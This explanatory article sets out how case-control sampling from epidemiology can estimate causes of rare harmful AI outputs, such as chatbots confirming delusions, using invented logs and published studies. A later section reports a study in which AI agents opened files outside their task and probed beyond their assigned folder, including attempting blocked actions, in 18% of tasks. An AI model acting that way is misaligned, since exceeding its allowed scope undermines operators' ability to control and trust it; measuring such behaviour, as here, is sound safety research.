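# Estimating the causes of rare harmful AI outputs from sampled interaction logs

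## Why rare harms are studied by sampling, and the terms this needs

A company that runs an AI chatbot usually keeps a log of its conversations, with details such as the model version and the time. A few of those conversations contain a harmful reply, and the company, a regulator or an outside researcher may want to know whether something about the deployment caused it. They can investigate this with case-control methods, without examining the whole log. They collect the harmful conversations, draw a modest sample from the whole log, and check whether the suspected cause is more common in the harmful group. Epidemiologists developed these methods to study rare diseases. The best-known early example is the 1950 study in which Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking to lung cancer, decades before anyone understood the molecular mechanism. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters,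 2026) cites their work as a precedent for studying AI systems whose inner workings remain opaque.

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues published misbehaviour rates from ChatGPT's live traffic in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 assistant turns (replies) between GPT-5 and its successor, GPT-5.1. The new model may have caused the increase, but OpenAI also changed system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) and other settings while its models were live. For many kinds of misbehaviour, the rate changed more while a single model was live than it did from one model to the next.

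### How rare the harms are, and why a judge is not enough

For the later GPT-5.4, the same measurements put self-harm content at 3.7 per 100,000 turns, hate at 39.0 and fabricated facts, common by comparison, at 322.3. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or 76 in 100,000. The unit of counting matters a good deal. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) puts possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07% of the users active in a given week but only 0.01% of messages. (Those are rates of distressed users and messages. Rates of harmful replies would be lower still.)

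At rates like these, a plain random sample is nearly useless for studying causes. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) calculate in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that an event must occur in about 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000. A random sample of 2,000 turns from GPT-5.4's traffic would contain, on average, 0.07 instances of self-harm content. Investigators therefore have to search for harmful conversations separately, usually with a judge, which is a model or person that labels outputs as harmful or not.

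If the log already records the harm, the model version and everything else of interest for every conversation, the investigator should count the whole log, because sampling would only throw information away. But even if an automated judge can label a million conversations, a causal study usually needs more than the judge's label.

Some of this work needs human readers, who are slow. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) is based on a manual reading of 900 records of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Many of the records are tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The psychiatrists and psychologists who worked with OpenAI reviewed just over 1,800 responses, and experts agreed with one another on whether a response was acceptable only 71 to 77% of the time.

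Other measurements take money or computing time. Medical researchers have long faced this problem, and *Causal Effect Estimation on Restricted Mean Survival Time in Case-Cohort Studies* (2026) covers the standard response, which is to measure the hard-to-measure variables, possibly including the suspected cause, only in the people who fell ill and in a random subset of the full study population. In an AI log, such a variable might be what the user really wanted, which may require carefully reading a long conversation. It might also be whether some internal feature of the model was active, which requires running the conversation through the model again.

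Privacy also restricts access to logs. Sharma and colleagues worked mostly from automated classifications and summaries, could analyse only single transcripts rather than a user's whole history, and viewed no user data without permission. Outsiders have even less access. Sheahan and Carroll point out that laboratories usually cannot share private conversations with them at all. An auditor might negotiate access to 2,000 redacted conversations, but access to a million would be much harder to get.

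### The terms, on an invented log

In a hypothetical log of 1,000,000 conversations, users pick the old or the new version of a model from a menu, and each version handles half the conversations. Across the whole log, the assistant tells a user that a delusional belief is true in 400 conversations.

| | New version | Old version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 300 | 100 |
| Not harmful | 499,700 | 499,900 |
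| All conversations | 500,000 | 500,000 |

Each of the 400 conversations is a *case*, a unit in which the harmful output occurred. In another study, the unit could be a single completion or a user. The *base* is all the units that, at the start of follow-up, could go on to become cases, here the full million conversations. The *exposure* is the model feature or deployment condition whose effect is being studied, here the new version.

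The *risk* is the number of cases divided by the number of units at the start, which is 60 per 100,000 with the new version and 20 per 100,000 with the old. Dividing the first by the second gives a *risk ratio* of 3. The *odds* are the number of cases divided by the number of non-cases, which is 300/499,700 with the new version and 100/499,900 with the old. Their ratio is 3.001. The two ratios nearly agree because subtracting 300 or 100 from half a million hardly changes it.

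Unlike the ratio of risks, the ratio of odds is the same whether the investigator compares the odds of harm between versions or the odds of exposure between cases and non-cases. Working along the rows of the table, dividing the odds of exposure among the cases (300 to 100) by the odds among the non-cases (499,700 to 499,900) again gives 3.001. An investigator who starts with a set of harmful conversations cannot calculate the risk of harm from it, since every conversation in it is harmful, but can count how many came from the new version.

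The investigator still needs to know how common the new version is overall, and can estimate this from a sample. A *control* is a unit sampled to show how common the exposure is in the population that produced the cases. If the investigator draws 1,600 controls at random from the base, about 800 will come from each version. The *odds ratio* is the odds of exposure among the cases divided by the odds among the controls, which here is (300/100)/(800/800) = 3.

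That took 2,000 conversations instead of a million, and the loss of precision is small. The usual approximation for the variance of the logarithm of this ratio is

1/300 + 1/100 + 1/800 + 1/800 ≈ 0.0158.

The cases contribute 0.0133 of that, and adding controls cannot reduce that amount. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values compatible with the data, runs from 2.4 to 3.8 with the full log and from 2.3 to 3.8 with the sample. Reading another 998,000 conversations barely narrows the interval because the main limit on precision is the 100 cases under the old version.

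A ratio of 3 does not necessarily mean that the new version tripled the risk. A causal claim depends on a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened in the same conversation if the other version had answered. The new version caused a harm if the harm occurred under it and would not have occurred under the old one. Nobody observes both outcomes in live use, but Williams and colleagues approximate the comparison by giving a different model the opening of a real conversation and having it write the next reply.

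In the invented log, people who want personal advice tend to choose the new version, and conversations about personal matters go wrong more often whichever version is answering. What the user came to do is therefore a *confounder*, a common cause of the exposure and the harm. Splitting the log by purpose exposes it:

| Purpose | Version | Conversations | Cases | Risk per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
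| Personal advice | New | 200,000 | 240 | 120 |
| Personal advice | Old | 100,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Anything else | New | 300,000 | 60 | 20 |
| Anything else | Old | 400,000 | 40 | 10 |

The new version doubles the risk for both kinds of user. This log was constructed with no confounder other than the kind of user, so 2 is the true effect, and the rest of the apparent tripling comes from which users chose which version. If the old version had handled the 500,000 conversations that went to the new one, they would have produced 150 harms instead of 300. An investigator who relied on the ratio of 3 would have predicted 100.

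### When the harm is common

Odds and risks differ noticeably when an outcome is not rare. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* (Pearce, 2026) considers an imaginary cohort (a defined group tracked over time) of 20,000 exposed and 20,000 unexposed people, followed for ten years.

| | Exposed | Unexposed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 6,000 | 3,000 | |
| Non-cases | 14,000 | 17,000 | |
| Person-years at risk | 170,000 | 185,000 | |
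| Risk (cases / everyone at the start) | 0.300 | 0.150 | 2.00 |
| Odds (cases / non-cases) | 0.429 | 0.176 | 2.43 |
| Rate (cases / person-years) | 0.035 | 0.016 | 2.18 |

The *rate* divides the number of cases by the total time that people spent at risk. Pearce assumes that cases fall ill halfway through the ten years on average, so each contributes five years instead of ten. A person who falls ill therefore counts fully in the denominator of the risk, for half of their time in the denominator of the rate, and not at all in the denominator of the odds. The exposed group has more cases, so its rate and odds denominators shrink more, which makes the rate ratio larger than the risk ratio and the odds ratio the largest of the three.

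For a chatbot, time at risk might be the number of turns in a conversation before the first harmful turn. AI researchers use "rate" more loosely. For example, OpenAI's figures per 100,000 turns are, strictly, risks with the turn as the unit.

The odds ratio and the risk ratio differ even when an outcome is much less common than the 22.5% in Pearce's example. In *A Regression-Based Method for Estimating Risks and Relative Risks in Case-Base Studies*, Chui and Lee (2013) simulated a population where 10% have the disease and set the odds ratio at 2.5, which corresponds to a risk ratio of 2.25. Some AI misbehaviour is that frequent. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) found that agents went beyond their assigned folder or otherwise overstepped the assignment in 18% of tasks. Reading an odds ratio for that behaviour as a risk ratio would overstate the effect.

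### Where the designs come from

A case-control study estimates one of the three ratios, depending on how its controls are chosen. The values here are from Pearce's cohort. *Case-base sampling* draws controls at random from the whole starting population, whether or not they later become cases, and gives the risk ratio, 2.00. *Survivor sampling* draws controls only from units that ended without harm, and gives the odds ratio, 2.43. In *risk-set sampling*, each time a case occurs, the investigator draws controls from the units still running and free of harm at that moment. This gives the rate ratio, 2.18.

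Chui and Lee trace the case-base design to Kupper and colleagues, who proposed it some forty years earlier as a hybrid of the case-control and cohort designs. Miettinen later named it. The design was attractive because it produced a risk ratio directly, without assuming that the disease was rare, but few people used it. Chui and Lee attribute this to a lack of tools. The existing formulas handled only a single yes-or-no exposure, and epidemiologists had no general regression method for adjusting for several variables at once until Chui and Lee supplied one.

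Prentice's case-cohort design, a close relative, did better. It also compares cases with a random subset of the whole group, but it follows that group forward in time and uses the timing of each event. Chui and Lee insist that the two designs are different, while Pearce uses "case-cohort sampling" for any draw from the full starting population. The distinction matters somewhat less for an AI log, because the log normally timestamps everything and the investigator can choose either analysis afterwards.

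According to Pearce, most modern case-control studies draw controls at the time of the event, which he calls density sampling. He says that researchers now rarely take controls only from people who finished the study without the disease.

### How far they have reached AI

These sampling designs have hardly been used on AI interaction logs so far. As of early December 2026, searches under the designs' names (case-control, nested, matched, case-base, case-cohort, outcome-dependent) turn up no published study that applies case-base or risk-set sampling to the logs of an AI system.

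The closest related work is by Jiang and Colditz, who ran a full cohort of 200 agents in a test environment and recorded every action, so they had no need to sample. They also argue that a study needs a base, because incident reports without a defined population at risk give neither rates nor valid comparisons. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) illustrates the problem with the OECD's monthly incident counts. Those counts rise when the press pays more attention, when more people use AI, and when each use becomes more dangerous, and the total alone does not show how much each contributed.

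Other work borrows from epidemiology for different purposes. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, study how AI affects people's health. They warn against relying on platform logs, which they compare to studying smoking with data only from cigarette buyers. The warning is sound when the question is whether using a chatbot is harmful, since the log contains no non-users. It applies much less to comparing two model versions, because the log includes users of both. Tempest-Walters proposes a standard way of scoring AI outputs and leaves population-level analysis to future studies. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the model itself, which helps establish how often rare failures happen rather than which deployment condition caused them.

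Two studies come closer to a case-control comparison, but both lack proper controls. *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024) compares 2,500 harmful conversations with 2,500 harmless ones and finds the harmful ones generally longer and more complex. The samples come from the top and bottom fifths of a harmlessness score. The middle three fifths had no chance of selection, so the harmless group cannot be used to estimate how long or complex conversations are in general. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) reports adjusted odds ratios from 207,443 assistant turns, all from the chats of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them. Such data can show what tends to precede a bad turn in those people's conversations, but explaining why these 19 came to harm and other users did not would require a sample of the other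 users.

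## Stating the causal question before sampling

An investigator can answer a causal question from a sample of a log only if the whole log would be enough to answer it. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2021), in *Identification of causal effects in case-control studies*, treat every case-control study as a cohort study with missing records, where the investigator's sampling scheme determines which records are missing. The investigator therefore has to define the causal question for all the logged conversations, including those nobody will read, before choosing any controls.

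Investigators usually state a causal question by describing a *target trial*, the randomised experiment they would run if they could. In *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2024) ask them to specify the eligibility rules, the interventions compared, how those interventions are assigned, the outcome, the start and end of follow-up, and the contrast reported. *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline* describes a 21-item reporting guideline, introduced in 2025, under which authors should state each of these and explain how they mapped it onto their data.

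Suppose a company wants to know whether *memory* makes its chatbot more likely to tell a user that a delusional belief is true. Memory here means that the system stores notes from a user's past conversations and gives the model the relevant ones later. The trial, and its imitation in the log, might look like this:

| Component | The trial | The log |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Every conversation opened in one month | The same |
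| Interventions | Memory on or off, from first message to last | The setting at the first message |
| Assignment | A coin toss as the conversation opens | The user's choice |
| Follow-up | First message until the conversation closes | The same |
| Outcome | Clinicians agree that the reply confirms a delusion | A judge's label, checked by readers |
| Contrast | Risk if all had memory / risk if none had | The same, after adjustment for topic |

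Writing the target trial to fit the available data can hide biases in those data. Moreno-Betancur, Wijesuriya and Carlin (2026) illustrate this in *The Ideal Trial* with a study of breastfeeding and asthma that had only parents' reports of the disease. If the investigator makes "parent-reported asthma" the target trial's outcome, the trial matches the data exactly, and errors in parents' reports are no longer counted as a possible bias. Moreno-Betancur and colleagues recommend first describing an ideal trial, with a clinical diagnosis, and then recording every departure from it. The outcome row above therefore has clinicians on one side and a judge on the other.

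### From the unit to the contrast

The right unit of analysis is usually the one a trial would randomise. The company could randomise every completion separately, but each reply builds on the ones before it. A delusion confirmed in the fourth turn makes another confirmation in the fifth more likely, whatever the fifth is assigned. The conversation is a better unit when a setting stays fixed from the first message to the last, and the user is better when the exposure works by building up over weeks. The choice of unit also changes how much weight each user gets, because someone with 200 conversations enters a per-conversation risk 200 times but a per-user risk only once. Penning de Vries and Groenwold urge epidemiologists to use individuals, rather than person-days, as their default unit, and a single turn in a chat is rather like a person-day.

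*Time zero* is the moment when follow-up starts. In a trial, a unit becomes eligible, receives its assignment and enters follow-up at nearly the same time. A log doesn't mark this moment, so investigators have to choose it afterwards, and many choose badly. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 200 observational drug studies in which over 75% had at least one avoidable bias from a misaligned time zero.

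One such error is to use later events to decide which conversations were exposed. An investigator might call a conversation "exposed" if the system retrieved a stored note at any point in it. If harm occurs in the second turn and the user leaves, a retrieval that would have come in the sixth never happens, and the conversation is counted as unexposed. This makes memory look protective. Epidemiologists call the time before the retrieval *immortal time*, because a conversation has to get through it unharmed to count as exposed. The distortion can be large. Hansford and colleagues describe a reanalysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which the flawed design gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, an apparent benefit, and the aligned design gave 1.12, which was compatible with the trial.

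Starting follow-up too late can hide early harm. Early observational work on hormone therapy compared women already taking it with women who were not, and found less heart disease among the users. A randomised trial later found more heart disease with the therapy. When researchers reanalysed the same observational data, comparing women *starting* the therapy with women not starting it, they also found more. Women harmed early were less likely to be among the established users. Similarly, people who had a bad experience with a chatbot's memory feature may have switched it off, or stopped using the chatbot, months before the log begins. Following only people who have just switched memory on avoids this problem, but they will have almost no stored notes, so an effect that depends on accumulated notes will take a while to appear.

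The exposure has to be something the trial could set. A memory switch qualifies easily. Other candidates are more doubtful, for reasons the consistency condition below makes precise.

The causal question needs to define the harm and the period over which it is counted. Memory may make conversations longer, giving harm more turns in which to occur. The effect of memory includes this lengthening if follow-up runs until the conversation ends, but excludes most of it if follow-up stops after twenty turns. Both versions of the question are legitimate, but their answers may differ, and Penning de Vries and Groenwold treat the interval between intervention and outcome as part of the quantity under study.

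The last choice is which contrast to estimate. An *intention-to-treat* effect compares units by their exposure at time zero, whatever happens afterwards, so a user who starts with memory on and turns it off at the fifth message still counts as exposed. A *per-protocol* effect compares having the exposure throughout with never having it. This choice determines which harms count as cases. In an example from Penning de Vries and Groenwold, five of nine hypothetical people fall ill. All five are cases for the intention-to-treat effect, but only three are for the per-protocol effect, because the other two changed exposure before falling ill. Estimating the per-protocol effect also requires data on why people switch, since exposures that change during a conversation have their own confounders.

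### Three conditions, and a log to test them on

Let A be 1 if memory is on and 0 if it is off, Y be 1 if the harm occurs, and L be the measured confounders. Y(1) is the outcome a conversation would have if the company set memory on, and Y(0) the outcome if it set memory off. Each conversation reveals at most one of the two. Three conditions allow the log to stand in for the trial:

- *Consistency*: if A = a, then Y = Y(a). The outcome in the log is the outcome that the intervention would have produced.
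- *Exchangeability*: Pr[Y(a)=1 | A=1, L=l] = Pr[Y(a)=1 | A=0, L=l], for a = 0 and 1 and every l. Among conversations alike on L, exposed and unexposed ones would have had the same risk under the same setting.
- *Positivity*: Pr[A=a | L=l] > 0, for a = 0 and 1 and every l that occurs in the base. Every kind of conversation had some chance of each setting.

Together they give

Pr[Y(a)=1] = Σ Pr[Y=1 | A=a, L=l] × Pr[L=l],

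where the sum runs over the values of L. The left side is the risk in a trial arm that nobody ran, and everything on the right can be counted in a log. Exchangeability lets the investigator use the conversations that actually had setting a to stand for all conversations with the same L. Positivity guarantees that some exist. Consistency turns their potential outcomes into recorded ones.

From here on, the invented log is larger, and the exposure is whether memory is on. The log holds 10 million conversations, 2 million on personal topics and 8 million on other topics. Memory is on in 60% of the personal conversations and 20% of the others.

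| Topic | Memory | Conversations | Cases | Risk per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | On | 1,200,000 | 480 | 40 |
| Personal | Off | 800,000 | 160 | 20 |
| Other | On | 1,600,000 | 64 | 4 |
| Other | Off | 6,400,000 | 128 | 2 |
| All | On | 2,800,000 | 544 | 19.4 |
| All | Off | 7,200,000 | 288 | 4.0 |

There are 832 cases. The crude risk ratio, from the last two rows, is 4.86. By construction, topic is the only confounder and the other conditions hold, so the formula applies. With memory on everywhere, the risk would be 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 4 = 11.2 per 100,000. With memory off everywhere, it would be 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.6. The true risk ratio is 2. (Inverse probability weights reach the same answer by another route.)

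The gap between 4.86 and 2 comes entirely from topic. Personal conversations are ten times as risky as others, and they make up 43% of conversations with memory on and 11% of those with it off. If memory had been off in all 2.8 million exposed conversations, they would have produced 272 harms, or 9.7 per 100,000, compared with 4.0 in the unexposed group. Topic alone therefore produces a ratio of 2.43, and memory doubles it to 4.86.

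Switching memory off for everyone would therefore prevent 272 of the 832 harms, or 33%. The crude ratio wrongly implies 432, or 52%. The 272 is a net figure, so if memory prevents some harms while causing others, it caused more than 272. For this reason, Hernán and Robins treat such an excess as a lower bound on the number of cases an exposure caused.

### Who gets the exposure

Confounding by topic is likely in real logs. Sharma and colleagues found that software development and similar technical work made up about 40% of use in their Claude.ai data and carried minimal risk of disempowering the user, while high-risk topics made up a smaller share.

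Comparisons between model versions have the same problem unless the model is chosen at random. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, give the example of a router, a program that sends each query to one of several models. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, that model can look worse in the log just because of the queries it received. The investigator has one advantage over a medical researcher here, because the log may contain all the router's inputs. When users pick the model themselves, the log usually doesn't include their reasons. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* tries to avoid this problem by comparing users within a single version.

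That removes every difference between versions, but the 2026 paper notes that unmeasured traits may still affect both what people use the model for and how they fare afterwards.

A system prompt often goes with a particular kind of user, because a business that writes a prompt for a companion app also attracts people who want a companion. People switch on tools such as web search when their question needs them. Context length, the amount of text given to the model, depends partly on how the conversation is going, since a user in distress may keep typing for hours.

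Calendar time is an easy confounder to overlook. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox, covering January 2000 to August 2001. Violations mounted as the agent's memory filled, but they also mounted for an agent with no memory. The emails had grown more sensitive as the company approached collapse. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers froze it at successive points and ran a fixed set of test inputs against each snapshot, pairing every run with a no-memory run. The rate of memory-induced violations rose as memory grew. This rate counts only pairs in which the memory run was unsafe and the no-memory run was safe, so it measures the harms that memory introduced rather than the net change in risk.

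No amount of data can confirm exchangeability, because the investigator would need to know how conversations with memory on would have gone with it off, and those outcomes are missing. Among people discussing personal topics, lonely people might keep memory on because they want a companion that remembers them, and might also be more prone to delusional conversations. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) starts from such a hidden user state. In its design, an experiment and simulated outputs identify the effect, and the log only makes the estimate more precise. The design assumes that the user's hidden state does not affect the output once the visible context and the model are fixed. That is reasonable for a system without memory. With memory, the stored notes carry information about the user into the reply, so they would have to count as part of the context.

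Positivity is easier to check, because its failures often show up as empty cells. Suppose that only a companion app has memory, and that it handles all the personal conversations and nothing else. If the risks are otherwise as in the table, the log would contain 2 million exposed conversations with a risk of 40 per 100,000 and 8 million unexposed ones with a risk of 2 per 100,000, a ratio of 20. Memory might have raised the risk twentyfold, or it might have had no effect while personal topics were twenty times as risky. The data fit both explanations and every split between them equally well, and a larger sample would not help. The investigator would have to find a product where the feature is sometimes on and sometimes off, or rely on a statistical model to extrapolate into the empty cells.

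The same thing happens when a new model version replaces the old one for everyone overnight and the risk also changes with the date, or when a type of request, such as a one-line translation, never occurs in a long context. But positivity matters only for the variables needed for exchangeability. If the companion app's users and topics were like everyone else's, the product would not be a confounder and its empty cells would not matter.

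### When one conversation affects another

Writing Y(1) and Y(0) for a conversation assumes that its outcome depends on its own exposure and not on any other conversation's. *Interference* occurs when that assumption fails. The standard example in *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* is contagious disease, where one person's exposure can make another person ill.

Memory tends to create interference because it is meant to carry information between conversations. If the assistant endorses a delusion on Monday and stores a note about it, the note may shape Thursday's conversation. Thursday's outcome then depends on Monday's memory setting as well as its own, so "the outcome with memory on" has no single value. Interference can also cross between people. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an office assistant at a medical practice that stores notes about one diabetic patient, retrieves them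 when another diabetic patient asks about medication, and includes them in the reply.

The simplest remedy is to use a larger unit. Taking the user as the unit puts Monday and Thursday in the same history, though for a shared assistant the unit might have to be the whole medical practice. Larger units leave fewer of them to compare, so estimates are less precise. The problem does not arise in the invented log, which was constructed so that each conversation's risk depends only on its own topic and setting.

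### Exposures that come in several versions

Consistency is nearly a truism for an on/off switch, but it is a demanding assumption when the same label covers different things. A system prompt telling the model to be "warm" can be worded in many ways, with different effects on the output. *Compared to What?* (2026) sets out three responses, which are to specify the wording until the remaining variation makes no difference, to vary it and show that the effect is stable, or to establish when an average over wordings is meaningful. The paper pursues the third. In a log, that average would cover the wordings operators happened to use, so it might not hold for next year's wordings.

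A model version also has this problem if the company changes its settings without changing its name. "Tool access" might mean that the model could have searched the web or that it actually searched. "Memory on" could describe a store of three notes or three thousand. It also leaves out the memory architecture, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that risk grew quite differently across architectures.

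Context length is the least well defined of the five. A context can reach 100,000 tokens because the user pasted in a contract, because the conversation ran for 300 turns, or because the system loaded old notes. Hernán and Robins illustrate this problem with a man who gains 20 kilograms. He has a fatal heart attack if he gains the weight by exercising less, but not if he gains it by eating more, so "gaining 20 kilograms" does not define a single outcome. A better question about context length would specify how the length is changed, such as by truncating every conversation at 20,000 tokens.

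An internal feature of the model, such as a pattern of activity that tends to accompany flattery, is a state in the same sense as body weight. The user's wording, a system prompt or further training can produce it, and each of these also changes other things. Engineers can sometimes force a feature on or off directly, which is a well-defined intervention, but ordinary logs contain no conversations in which they did so. In those conversations, something in the text activated the feature, so using them to predict the effect of forcing it off assumes that how it became active makes no difference. The feature may also be active because the model has already begun a harmful reply, which would reverse cause and effect.

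Epidemiologists disagree about how much of this matters. Pearl, in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, accepts that body mass index is a crude proxy for obesity but argues that whether obesity has a well-defined effect does not depend on how hard it is to measure. Vandenbroucke and colleagues (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, object that if states cannot be causes, then high cholesterol and inherited cancer mutations cannot be either, and epidemiologists would study only interventions. Hernán and Robins hold a milder view than the one Vandenbroucke and colleagues criticize. They allow interventions that nobody can yet carry out, and consider the effects of genes well enough defined even before anyone could edit one. Pearl's position is workable for someone trying to understand a model, but someone deciding what to change in a deployment still has to name the change, because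 the number of harms prevented depends on which change is made.

### A cohort of curious agents

An agent's habits raise the same difficulty. Jiang and Colditz ran two cohorts of AI agents, one on the accuracy of their analyses and one on safety. The safety cohort had 200 agents, built on nine models from five developers, and each agent did the same 18 data-analysis tasks in the same order. The researchers told every agent which files a task needed and that the other files in its folder were not part of the task, but did not tell it to open or avoid them. Opening one of these other files counted as *curiosity*. The outcome was *probing*, which meant going beyond the assignment, for instance by listing directories outside the folder, searching the system or trying something the environment blocked.

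The agents completed all 3,600 tasks. Curiosity occurred in 834 tasks (23%), involving 110 agents, and probing occurred in 641 tasks (18%), involving 72 agents. Fixed rules scored every command, and a separate model agreed with the rules on more than 98% of tasks for both behaviours.

Follow-up restarts at the first command of each task and ends at the first probe or the end of the task. Only curiosity that came before the probe counts as exposure. These rules prevent immortal time bias. The main comparison is between agents that had been curious earlier in the current task and agents that had never been curious. Agents that had been curious only in previous tasks form a separate group, like former smokers in a study of smoking. After adjustment for model, task and command number, the odds ratio was 1.96. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.08 to 3.55, and its lower end is close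 to 1, which would mean no association.

Because probing is common, the odds ratio overstates the risk ratio. With a baseline risk p, the conversion is

risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 − p + p × odds ratio).

If never-curious agents probe in 15% of tasks, the risk ratio is 1.96 / (0.85 + 0.294) ≈ 1.7, a rise from 15% to about 26%. The 15% is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. The 72 agents that probed did so in about nine of their 18 tasks on average, and for an agent with a 50% baseline, the same odds ratio means a risk ratio of only 1.3. The regression also adjusts for command number, so it may compare odds from one command to the next. In that case, the baseline is the much smaller chance of probing at a given command, and the risk ratio for that command would be close to 1.96.

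If the association is causal, Jiang and Colditz estimate that preventing curiosity could prevent 25% of probing events (95% confidence interval 5% to 38%), and they suggest limiting which files an agent can open. They acknowledge that unmeasured confounding could remain. One possible confounder is the plan an agent forms at the start of a task. An agent that decides to survey its surroundings before working may open the spare files and then look outside the folder, even if opening the files has no effect on whether it looks outside. Two agents on the same model and task can form different plans, so adjusting for model and task does not remove this confounding.

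Over the 18 tasks, curiosity fell from 32% in the first six to 19% in the rest, while probing stayed between 17% and 19%. This is weak evidence against a causal effect, because with a risk ratio of 1.7, a fall in curiosity of that size would lower probing only from about 18% to about 17%.

It is also unclear which intervention the 25% refers to. Jiang and Colditz chose to observe curiosity rather than assign it, because they argued that an agent told to be curious shows obedience instead. But *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* explains that consistency requires choosing an exposure and receiving it to have the same effect on the outcome. An operator could delete the spare files, lock them, tell the agent to leave them alone, or retrain the model. Deleting the files would leave the agent's plan intact. Locking them might raise the count, since trying something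 the environment blocks is a form of probing. An instruction might also make the agent more careful about everything else, and retraining would change the model, which the analysis holds fixed.

Every agent in the cohort could open every file in its folder, so none of them provides direct evidence about the effect of a file limit. An operator who treats the 25% as the benefit of a limit must assume that an agent blocked from opening a spare file would behave like an agent that could have opened one but didn't.

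## Finding and confirming the harmful cases

In the target trial for the memory question, clinicians decide whether a reply confirmed a delusion. They cannot read 10 million conversations, so investigators usually look for cases in three steps. A cheap model screens the whole log and discards conversations that are clearly irrelevant. A stronger, more expensive judge labels the rest against a written definition of the harm. People then read some or all of the flagged conversations and confirm or reject each one. True cases can drop out at any step, and false ones can get through. Depending on their type, these errors can leave the estimated risk ratio unchanged or move it so close to 1 that the effect nearly disappears.

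### The pipeline on 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues carried out the first two steps on a random sample of 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened them and passed on 110,233, or 7.35%. It dropped conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. A severe rating for *reality distortion potential* meant the assistant had confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information. About 1,140 conversations received that rating, which is the 0.076% of the whole sample quoted earlier.

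To test the screen, the researchers ran both models on 5,000 conversations that users had rated. The screen kept almost 90% of those in which the larger model found anything moderate or severe. That figure measures agreement between two models from the same family, so it would not reveal a kind of harm that both overlook. Medical database research has a similar problem. *Usefulness and caveats of real-world data for research on hypertension* notes that researchers often cite consistency within a single database as proof that a disease definition is valid, and argues that the standard should be specialists' assessment of medical records.

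The comparison with human judgment was much smaller. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, and Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 74% figure is more relevant to a count of severe cases, because rating a moderate conversation as severe adds a false case but counts as "within one level". Fifty conversations are also far too few to measure a low false-alarm rate. Even if all 50 had been harmless and the judge had flagged none of them, its false-alarm rate could have been nearly 6%, more than 70 times the 0.076% under study.

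For privacy reasons, nobody read the raw conversations in the main sample, so the study has no third step. Its automated summaries show some false alarms. The *authority projection* scale was meant to catch users who treat the AI as their superior, but among 539 flagged conversations, the second most common pattern was the reverse, with users making the AI call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's limitations and warn against reading their rates as precise estimates.

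### Risk factors labelled from the same transcript

Opus 4.5 rated four *amplifying factors*: authority projection and the user's vulnerability, attachment to the AI and reliance on it. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. The more severe these factors were, the more often the model also rated the potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions as moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues present these results as associations. The design cannot support a causal claim, because the same model made both ratings from the same transcript.

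A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose vulnerability and harm are unrelated, and each truly occurs in 1,000 of a million conversations. The judge labels all of these correctly, but it mistakes another 1,000 conversations, perhaps dark fiction, for real crises and labels them both vulnerable and harmful. About 2,000 conversations now have the vulnerability label, and half of those also have the harm label, compared with 0.1% of the rest. The apparent risk ratio is about 500, entirely because of judge error. Fiction is a realistic source of such errors, since one of the study's vulnerability clusters consists of long role-plays in which fictional characters are suicidal or abused.

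Even perfect labels would leave the order of events unclear. The judge rated vulnerability from the whole transcript, so a user who broke down after the assistant endorsed a conspiracy theory would count as vulnerable. The definitions also overlap, since repeatedly asking the AI what to do can count towards authority projection and the potential to distort actions. Longer conversations give both more chances to appear.

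An investigator studying vulnerability as an exposure could have one rater label it using only the messages before the first harmful reply, and a different rater label the replies. Memory settings and model versions are easier to study because the system records them, so no judge has to infer them.

### How many flagged conversations are harmful

A judge's *sensitivity* (Se) is the share of harmful conversations that it flags. Its *specificity* (Sp) is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves alone, so its false-alarm rate is 1 − Sp. If the true risk is R, then

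share flagged = Se × R + (1 − Sp) × (1 − R).

The first term counts true cases and the second counts false alarms. The share of flagged conversations that are truly harmful is therefore

Se × R / [Se × R + (1 − Sp) × (1 − R)].

Epidemiologists call this the positive predictive value. AI researchers call it precision, and they call sensitivity recall.

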